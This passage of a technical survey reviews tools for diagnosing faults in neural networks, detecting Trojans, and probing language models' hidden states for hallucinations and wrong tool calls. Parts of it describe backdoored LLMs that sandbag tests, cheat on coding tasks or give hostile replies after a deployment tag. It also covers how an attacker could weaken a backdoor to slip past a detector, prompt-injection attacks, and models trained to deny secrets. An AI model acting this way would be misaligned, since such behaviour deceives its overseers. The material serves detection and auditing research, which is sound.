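| Wrong labels | 75% | 79% | 58% | 64% |
| Removed layers | 63% | 59% | 48% | 54% |

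Some of these decisions were close. For the ResNet with missing layers, DeepMorph attributed 48% of the failures to the structure and 43% to missing examples. The three shares always add up to 100%, so DeepMorph would also diagnose a defect in a sound network that fails only on blurred images. A test on networks without inserted defects would show how misleading this is.

### An independent test of the diagnostic tools

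Developers mostly tested these tools on their own collections of faults. Humbatova and colleagues compared four tools on the same 33 faulty models, 17 with inserted faults and 16 with real ones. Real faults were hard to find, and earlier researchers had reproduced only 9 of the 58 in DeepFD's benchmark. DEFault's 52 real programs also come from that benchmark.

Suppose the known fix changes the loss function and the learning rate, and a tool reports the learning rate, the activation function and the batch size. The tool has found one of the two faults, so its recall is 1/2. Only one of its three reports is right, so its precision is 1/3.

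DeepFD had the best average recall, 0.33, when judged against the single known fix. The study's summary gives the best precision as 0.21, but its results section gives 0.23 for NeuraLint, a tool that checks a program against 23 rules without running it. The recall figure also overstates DeepFD's performance, because it counts five reports that correctly identify a wrong activation function but not the layer it is in. Without those reports, DeepFD's recall falls to 0.20, about the same as NeuraLint's 0.19.

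But many faulty models have more than one good fix. In the example above, changing only the activation function might improve accuracy as much as the known fix, and the tool's recall against this second fix would be 1. To find such alternatives, Humbatova and colleagues changed one setting at a time, trained each new model ten times, and continued from the five best models that were no worse than the one before. They allowed 48 hours for each fault and found alternative fixes for 22 of the 33 faults.

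| Tool | Recall, known fix | Recall, any accepted fix | Precision, all accepted fixes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 278 s |
| NeuraLint | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 7 s |
| UMLAUT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 46 s |
| DeepDiagnosis | below 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 33 s |

After this change, DeepFD's average precision is 0.32 over all 33 faults. The 0.37 in the study's summary is its average on the real faults alone.

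Accepting equivalent fixes is fairer to the tools, but it also makes the test easier. Humbatova and colleagues use the highest recall over all accepted fixes, so adding fixes can never lower the score. One digit classifier had 291 alternative fixes, and a random list of faults would probably match at least one. Scoring random lists of the same length in the same way would show how much of the improvement reflects better diagnosis.

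DeepFD had higher recall than NeuraLint, but the difference was not statistically significant, and DeepFD had to record 20 training runs while NeuraLint needed none. Part of DeepFD's advantage on real faults may also come from the benchmark, because some of the faults in it are from the collection that DeepFD's developers used to choose its five fault types.

UMLAUT, which combines fixed rules with checks during training, produced a suggestion to use the softmax function in the last layer for 31 of the 33 models. DeepDiagnosis produced the same suggestion for 19 of the 28 models it could handle. In more than half of these cases, the layer already used softmax. Humbatova and colleagues left these misleading suggestions out of the two tools' scores, which would otherwise have been worse.

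### Running one model under two software libraries

A developer who has a correct version of a model can compare the faulty version's activations with it instead of inferring the fault from symptoms. The closest comparison is between two copies with the same weights that run under different software libraries. Apart from rounding, they should produce the same activations for the same input. Jahan and colleagues list CRADLE, a 2019 tool, as an example of this approach. It looks for bugs in the libraries by running models on several of them and tracking anomalies.

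Suppose the first library runs the example network correctly and the second subtracts the constant in score B instead of adding it. For the input (1, 1), a developer would record:

| Layer | First library | Second library |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden: h1, h2, h3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Scores: A, B | 0, 1.5 | 0, 0.5 |

Both copies output the label B, so comparing labels would miss the bug. Their scores differ but their hidden layers match, so the bug is in the final calculation. A test suite with full neuron coverage missed this same bug earlier. Comparing the model with a reference copy finds it using a single input that both copies label correctly.

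In a deeper network, an error in one layer carries over to the layers after it. If the average differences in five successive layers are 0.000001, 0.000002, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the developer should look first at the third layer's operation. Small rounding differences can also grow from layer to layer, so a sudden jump is better evidence of an error than a gradual increase.

The method finds only mistakes that the libraries don't share. It can't reveal faults in the weights, because both copies have the same weights.

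### Activation histograms

Such a neuron-by-neuron comparison doesn't work for two networks from separate training runs. If we swap h1 and h2 in the example network, together with their connections, the network still gives every input the same label, but the first neuron now responds to the inputs that used to activate the second. Training starts from random weights, so different neurons can take on the same role in each run. Individual activations can therefore differ widely between networks with the same structure, training data and accuracy.

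In 2024, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing the distribution of a layer's activations instead, which they found to be steadier. They call this distribution a spectrum. It is a histogram:

1. Run a set of inputs and collect all the activations in one layer.
2. Rescale them to a common range and divide this range into equal sections, called bins.
3. Count the activations in each bin and divide by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.

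Suppose one model has 70% of its activations in the lowest of three bins, 20% in the middle and 10% in the highest. Another has 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance between the histograms (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is:

√((0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.2 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.2)²) = √0.06 = 0.245

A histogram doesn't record which neuron produced which activation, and this can hide a fault. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the original example network gives the labels A, A and B, while the mutant that lacks the connection from h2 to score A gives A, B and B. For each label, in both networks, two thirds of the hidden activations are 0 and one third are 1, so the distance between the histograms is zero. Keeping the neurons separate reveals the change, because the average activation of h2 for inputs labelled B is 0 in the original and 0.5 in the mutant.

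Even so, histograms appear to contain some information about training faults. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) report in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* that the 2024 work used histograms to group models with similar faults and predict the fault type. They describe the accuracy as reasonable but give no figure, so this is weaker evidence than the tests of DeepFD and DEFault.

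### Detecting Trojans in updated models

Pasini and colleagues use histograms to detect Trojans, also called backdoors. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by adding altered examples to the training data. For example, a classifier might label any image that contains a certain small patch as a car. It still labels ordinary images correctly, so its test accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

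Companies often update a model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data that they may not have checked. Pasini and colleagues' method, MIST, compares the updated model with its predecessor. It first measures how much harmless updates change the histograms:

1. Split the trusted training data into two halves. Train a new model on the first half and fine-tune it on the second.
2. Run the same clean test images before and after fine-tuning, and sort them by predicted class.
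3. For each class, build a histogram of the last convolutional layer's values before the activation function, and compute the distance between the two versions.
4. Repeat this for 15 different splits to obtain the usual distances and their variation.

For a new update, MIST computes the same distances between the updated model and its predecessor. It then combines them into a single Mahalanobis distance from their usual values, which accounts for how the classes vary together. With ten classes, it raises an alarm if the squared distance exceeds 29.6, a limit that in theory flags one harmless update in a thousand. None of these steps requires an image that contains the attacker's trigger.

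Pasini and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on four image datasets, with ten Trojaned models for each combination and ten clean models for each dataset. In a second experiment, they inserted one harmless update before the update under test. The table gives the number of models that MIST flagged:

| Dataset | Trojaned, one update | Clean, one update | Trojaned, extra update | Clean, extra update |
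|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

The average accuracy was 0.95 after one update and 0.89 with the extra update. Pasini and colleagues call the second experiment multi-step, but it doesn't show what happens after many updates.

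The fall in accuracy comes entirely from false alarms. MIST detected slightly more Trojans in the second experiment, but it also flagged 6 of the 40 clean models, or 15%, instead of the intended 0.1%. At that rate, if one update in a hundred contained a Trojan, only about 6% of the alarms would be correct. Forty models are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the theoretical limit is clearly too strict once a model has moved away from its starting point. Pasini and colleagues suggest remeasuring the harmless changes when new clean data become available.

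The harmless updates in step 1 also use two halves of the same dataset. In practice, companies often update a model because the data have changed, for example when a traffic-sign classifier has to work in another country. Such an update could alter the histograms more than the updates tested did and cause further false alarms.

### Matching a second language model to a suspect

A company that downloads a language model may not have its predecessor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start instead from another public model that they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor. A direct comparison would be of little use, because two language models differ on almost every prompt. They therefore train the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal computation:

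1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and store its hidden states at the last token of each prompt.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its hidden states on these prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
3. Run new prompts through both models and rank them by the remaining difference.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to activate a hidden behaviour, so the anchor doesn't learn to reproduce it. A large remaining difference may then indicate that the suspect is computing something unusual. The score for a prompt x is:

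difference(x) = Σ over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two hidden states)

A layer contributes 0 if the two hidden states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In one experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ordinary mentions of Harry Potter averaged about 6 standard deviations above the mean of all groups, and obsessions with other fictional worlds averaged 2.7 above. Neither group meets the condition for the hidden behaviour, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what that condition is.

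The table shows results for several suspects. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last two columns give the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour.

| Suspect's behaviour | Ranking score: random / method | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
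|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotation | 0.18 / 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Hostile reply after a deployment tag | 0.17 / 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 0.17 / 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.14 / 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 / 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method works for quite different behaviours, although the signal for censorship is weak. The ranking for the model that cheats was perfect, but this is less impressive because only one group was relevant and the researchers had included some groups close to the triggers. The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompts resemble it. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

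Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to stay close to the anchor. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the behaviour this way without losing it, but their figures suggest that a weakened version could be hidden. In one setting, the Voldemort behaviour still occurred on 48% of the trigger prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss that group, and an attacker might accept a Trojan that works about half the time.

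### What a reference adds, and what happens without one

Comparing a model's activations with a reference lets a tester detect a fault without knowing in advance what it looks like. A difference is stronger evidence of a fault when the two models should agree closely. Copies with the same weights should agree almost exactly. A model and its updated version should differ somewhat, so MIST has to measure harmless updates first. Two independently developed language models may differ for many innocent reasons, such as being trained to refuse different requests. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate such differences from tampering.

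Without a reference, a detector must rely on assumptions about the fault. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that a Trojan has a small trigger. It searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give images the same label, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of an attack. This works poorly if the trigger is spread over the whole image or differs from image to image. On the models from MIST's first experiment, Neural Cleanse had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. ABS, which stimulates individual neurons and observes the effect, reached 0.73, and FeatuRE, which looks for triggers in the network's internal features, reached 0.75.

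MIST has access to the clean predecessor and these other methods don't, so its lead over them doesn't show that histograms are the better signal. A fairer test would give another method the same predecessor. For example, applying MIST's calculation to the class scores would show whether the hidden layer provides any information beyond the outputs.

A comparison also fails if the reference has the same fault as the model under test. If the predecessor already contains a Trojan, a harmless update changes its histograms only slightly, and MIST will pass the new version. MIST therefore requires the first model in the series to be trained on fully trusted data, and someone has to check that data by other means. If an anchor shares the suspect's hidden behaviour, there may be no difference to detect.

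## Hidden states of language models compared with their outputs

A language model usually answers in free text rather than with a label from a fixed list, and many different sentences can be correct. A hallucination is fluent text that is false or unsupported. To find hallucinations in a test, someone has to compare the meaning of each answer with a known correct answer.

In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to label answers as hallucinations or not, giving it the correct answer and supporting documents. Four students checked its labels on 1,602 answers and agreed with 97.42% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.02% of the others. Such grading works only for questions with known answers. Once a model is in use, a detector has to estimate from the outputs or the hidden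 states whether an answer is wrong. LUNA sorts hidden states into groups and scores the groups, while a probe takes the hidden state directly as its input.

### Training a probe

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect wrong tool calls, the structured commands with which a language model operates other software. Their procedure is typical:

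1. Choose a layer and a token. They recorded every fifth layer at the last token of the tool call, where the hidden state can reflect the whole request and the whole call.
2. Run the model on tasks with known answers and store one hidden state per layer for each call.
3. Label each call as correct or incorrect.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the calls.
5. Measure how well each probe ranks the remaining 30%.

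Their probe is a logistic regression. For a hidden state h, it learns a list of weights w and a constant b:

probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Suppose that the hidden state h has two numbers and that w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. The hidden state (1, 0.5) gives w · h + b = 1 and an error probability of 0.73. The hidden state (0.2, 0.9) gives −1 and a probability of 0.27.

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, but Yeats and colleagues had only 525 training calls per model. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Penalising large weights reduces this problem, but only results on unseen calls count as evidence. Answers to the same question should also not appear in both the training and test sets, because the probe may then rely on features of the question rather than features that errors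 have in common.

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, an early probe for true and false statements, in 2023. It is still a standard baseline.

### Scores that need no labelled answers

Some methods use hidden states to detect likely errors without any examples of wrong answers. INSIDE, published in 2024, asks the model the same question several times and compares the hidden states of the answers. Its score, EigenScore, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix. It measures the volume over which the answers spread, much like the determinant that Kim and colleagues suggested for NLC. If the eigenvalues are all 0.01, the score is −4.6. If they are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, it is −1.0, which indicates less agreement and a higher risk of error. If the model gives the same false answer every time, the score is low, and comparing the texts would also show agreement.

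Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, need only one answer. They combine two measurements:

- **Dispersion** is the average distance between the hidden states of the answer's tokens and their mean, averaged over the layers.
- **Drift** is the average distance that the mean hidden state of the key tokens moves from one layer to the next. The key tokens are those that receive the most attention from the last token.

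If an answer has two tokens whose hidden states in some layer are (0, 0) and (6, 8), their mean is (3, 4) and the dispersion in that layer is 5. Ding and colleagues expect wrong answers to have low dispersion and low drift. On school mathematics problems, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.74 and drift 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The combined score's advantage over output-based scores varied widely. For Qwen1.5-7B on the same problems, the combined score reached 0.745, compared with 0.737 for the best output-based score. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions about theorems, the figures were 0.764 and 0.506. Answer length may explain part of these differences, since a single-token answer has a dispersion of zero whatever it contains. A comparison with answer length alone would settle whether it does.

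### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

Most detector developers choose their own models, datasets and sampling settings, so their published results are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four language models. The 17 datasets cover factual questions, summaries, mathematics, code, tool calls and several languages. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using reference answers.

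The table shows six of the detectors. Each AUROC is an average in which every dataset has equal weight.

| Detector | What it reads | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | texts of repeated answers | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | probability that the model calls its answer false | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
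| EigenScore | hidden states of repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| MIND | hidden states of one answer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | hidden states of one answer, with labels | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Access to hidden states doesn't guarantee a better detector. EigenScore did worse than self-evaluation on all four models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the eight detectors that use internal signals averaged 0.659, slightly below the averages for those that use token probabilities (0.665) or only text (0.661). But the best detectors that use hidden states, SAPLMA and MIND, beat the best output-based ones by about four to six percentage points on every model.

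The detectors' scores varied widely by task. On tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA reached 0.93 and perplexity 0.83. On summaries, no detector exceeded 0.70 for any of the four models. On code from Llama-3.2-3B, self-evaluation and EigenScore both scored 0.77, above SAPLMA's 0.73. One of the two code datasets, HumanEval, has few problems, and only a fifth of them were used for testing, so small differences on it mean little.

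SAPLMA's lead also comes partly from its training on labelled answers to questions in the same dataset, whereas perplexity and self-evaluation used no labels. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on signals from the model's output, using the same labels.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) argues that many earlier results were inflated by how researchers built the test data. In four of the six datasets it examined, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using hidden states. The measure uses the reference answer, which a real detector wouldn't have. The result therefore shows that the texts revealed the label, but not that every probe relied on this.

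On HaluBench, whose prompts contain no answers, SAPLMA and another trained probe still scored about 0.91, while methods that did not use labels scored close to chance. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. These results conflict with *OpenHalDet*, where SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth and MIND scored 0.63 to 0.84. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 100 of them for testing, which may be too few to train a probe on such varied material. One study also had experts label the answers, while the other used a language model.

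### What hidden states add to the outputs

A probe can have a high AUROC and still be of little use, if the outputs reveal the same errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured the difference directly. They trained one error detector on as much output-side information as they could collect, then added the hidden states and recorded the change in AUROC:

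gain = AUROC(outputs and hidden states) − AUROC(outputs)

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In open recall, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its identifier from a public catalogue. An answer counts as an error if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. A real identifier for the wrong technique passes, so the task measures whether the model invents identifiers, not whether it chooses the right one. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four options.

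The output-side information forms five blocks:

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the answer | identifiers in the answer | chosen letter |
| Surface form | length, layout, number and position of identifiers | lengths of the options, words they share |
| Text | full answer | text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, stated confidence | probabilities of the four letters, agreement between repeated answers |
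| Prompt | prompt and type of task | question and all options |

A separate logistic regression turned each of the five blocks into an error score, and another combined the scores. For the hidden states, Li, Ma and Wang chose a layer about 70% of the way through the model. They averaged its hidden states over the tokens of the identifiers or, in the multiple-choice task, took the state at the answer letter. Another logistic regression turned the result into a sixth score for the combination. Answers to the same prompt never appeared in both the training and the test data.

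| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

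All four gains are positive but small compared with what the hidden states achieve alone. The hidden states alone did better on open recall than on multiple choice, but they added less to open recall.

The reason is a ceiling effect. For Qwen's open recall, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, because a detector that has seen which identifiers are invented can recognise them again. All five blocks together reached 0.9889, so a perfect detector would have scored only 0.0111 higher.

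The gains look more similar when measured as proportional reductions in ranking errors. The ranking error rate, one minus the AUROC, is the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, that a detector puts in the wrong order. Adding hidden states removed about 14% of these errors for both models on open recall and 16% for Qwen on multiple choice.

Llama's multiple-choice gain stands out at 24% of the remaining mistakes, although its baseline lacked some of the available text. Llama usually explained its choice, with a median response of 886 characters, but the text block contained only the chosen option. When Li, Ma and Wang added the full response, the baseline rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and the gain fell to 0.0387, or 17% of the remaining mistakes. Qwen usually answered with a single letter, so the same change hardly affected its gain.

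Leaving out the generation signals had a much larger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.5684, and the gain from hidden states rose to 0.2567. Against this weaker baseline, hidden states appear to add nine times as much, although the final detector is worse, with an AUROC of 0.8251 instead of 0.8487.

For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the generation signals alone reached 0.8256, slightly more than the combined baseline of all five blocks. The improvement is 0.0231 over that single block, compared with 0.0289 over the combined baseline.

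**Other ways of reading the hidden states.** Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network reduced the multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For open recall, Li, Ma and Wang turned each identifier into a statement that it exists in the catalogue and recorded the hidden states for that statement. This raised the AUROC of the hidden states alone from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but it raised the gain only to 0.0043. More than 93% of the test statements occurred word for word in the training data, so the probe may have memorised identifiers.

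Li, Ma and Wang wanted to test the detectors on identifiers that never occur in training, but the prompts and identifiers overlapped too much for a clean split. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five groups, used each in turn for testing, and recomputed the labels and hidden states for that group. The baseline's score fell to 0.8094, and adding hidden states raised it by 0.0285. They treat this as a different task and don't claim that it shows how the detectors handle new identifiers.

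The researchers fixed the rules for the main Qwen analysis before they looked at the labels, so that analysis is more trustworthy than the later Llama runs. The study covers two fairly small models and one subject. It reports only AUROC, with no detection or false alarm rates for a monitor.

### New datasets and wrong tool calls

A developer can't collect labelled examples of every kind of error in advance, so a probe is more useful if it works on data unlike its training data. The evidence that probes do this is mixed. Li, Ma and Wang cite a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that probes generalised to other datasets only slightly better than a baseline that used output scores. Su and colleagues tested SAPLMA on six sets of factual questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, below the average of 0.81 that *OpenHalDet* reports for the same model on questions.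 *OpenHalDet* trained the probe separately for each dataset, which may explain much of the gap.

Yeats and colleagues tested 18 models on tool calls and left out those that got 20% or more of the calls wrong. Most of their probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Probes on models with 70 billion weights scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion, and the middle to late layers worked best. Some errors, such as a call that the software can't parse, are easy to find without a probe, but an argument of the right type with the wrong value is harder to find.

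They also trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing arguments, and tested them on others, such as wrong argument types and invented tool names. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, so the probes had learned something that different errors have in common, at least within one benchmark of short, clearly defined tasks. Each model's test set had 225 calls and fewer than 45 errors, so figures for individual models are rough.

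In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) made the task harder and added baselines based on the model's outputs. They trained probes on ordinary tool use and tested them on unseen tasks, with and without attacks such as prompt injection. The simplest baseline was token entropy averaged over the tool call. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each cell gives the AUROC of the probe, then that of token entropy.

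| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | System override | Tool poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, 9B | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.76 |

Token entropy did better than the probe in all 12 cases and needs no training. Most of the differences could be due to chance, because there were only 96 groups of tasks. Six of the 72 comparisons between the probe and three output-based baselines remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. All six are for Qwen2.5-14B under the system override, where the probe ranked wrong calls below right ones more often than not.

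The comparison favours the outputs in one respect, because token entropy was computed from the finished tool call, while the probe used only the last token before the call began. Bhandari and Lingthep also used the last layer, which Yeats and colleagues found may not be the best choice. It would be fairer to compare token entropy with a probe on a middle layer at the end of the call.

### Information that the model does not use

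A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about errors. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it produces the answer. The mutant of the example network, in which h2 has no connection to score A, makes the difference clear:

| Input | h2 | h3 | Scores A and B | Label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | B | A |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | B | B |

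The scores are the same for both inputs, so the tester can't tell from them which label is wrong. A probe with the rule "h2 − h3 > 0.5" flags every input that this mutant gets wrong and no others, even though h2 has no influence on the output. The tester could also have predicted the errors from x1 and x2, so a fair output-side baseline includes the prompt.

Some probes succeed because they memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) described control tasks, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For open recall, one could give each identifier the same random label everywhere it occurs and test the probe on new prompts. If the probe predicted the random labels almost as well as the real ones, it would mainly be recognising identifiers. If it predicted the real labels much better, that would suggest that the hidden states separate real identifiers from invented ones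 in a more general way. Li, Ma and Wang consider memorised identifiers a possible explanation for their results and have not separated it from generalisation.

Researchers use control tasks to check the probe itself and interventions to check whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In an intervention, the researcher changes the hidden state along the direction given by the probe's weights, lets the model continue, and checks whether the answer changes. Hussain and Kantarcioglu suggest that the weights of their own probe could be used this way. The test needs a comparison with changes of the same size in random directions, because a large enough change to any hidden state can spoil an answer. If only the probe's direction has a consistent effect on truthfulness, the model probably uses that information. If nothing changes, the information may be unused, or another part of the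 model may hold a copy.

A direction in a model's hidden states may predict errors even if it doesn't affect the model's answers, so a monitor can still use it. But a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know whether it does affect them. And a probe that relies on a coincidence in its training data can fail when conditions change.

### Testing models without access to their hidden states

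Testers outside the company that developed a model usually can't train a probe on it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) report in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* that external auditors who examine models before release generally see only inputs and outputs.

For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, Li, Ma and Wang obtained an AUROC of 0.57 from the text and prompt alone. Adding token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers raised it to 0.82, and adding hidden states as well raised it to 0.85. On this task, an outside tester without access to hidden states therefore loses fairly little if they can obtain probabilities and repeated answers, but much more if they receive only a single answer without probabilities.

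Another option is to run the closed model's answer through an open model and train a probe on the open model's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this on answers from several models, two of them closed. The probe scored 0.894 on all RAGTruth answers combined and 0.859 when averaged across tasks. The combined score is higher partly because hallucinations are more common in some tasks and models, so a detector can score better by recognising the task. The average across tasks is still far above the results in *PARALLAX* on the same dataset. The open model computes its hidden states from the text alone, so this is an output-side method. It can detect claims that the source documents don't support, but not information that the closed model computed and left out of its answer.

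A tester can also check the answer against retrieved documents. Su and colleagues compared this with detectors that use the model's own signals, and neither approach was consistently better. Retrieval failed when the search found nothing useful. One model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film, but the search returned no passage about her and the answer was marked as a hallucination. The two approaches tend to make different mistakes. When a method of one type was wrong, a method of the other type was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same type. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of search questions, combining token entropy with retrieval gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the two methods alone.

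Hidden states seem most promising when a model withholds information. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. They then gave another language model clues and let it guess the secret. Some clues came from the hidden states, such as the words the model would produce if a middle layer were its last. These clues improved the guesses, but the most effective techniques used only text. One was to write the beginning of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model complete it. This requires an interface that lets the tester write part of the reply, but no access to activations.
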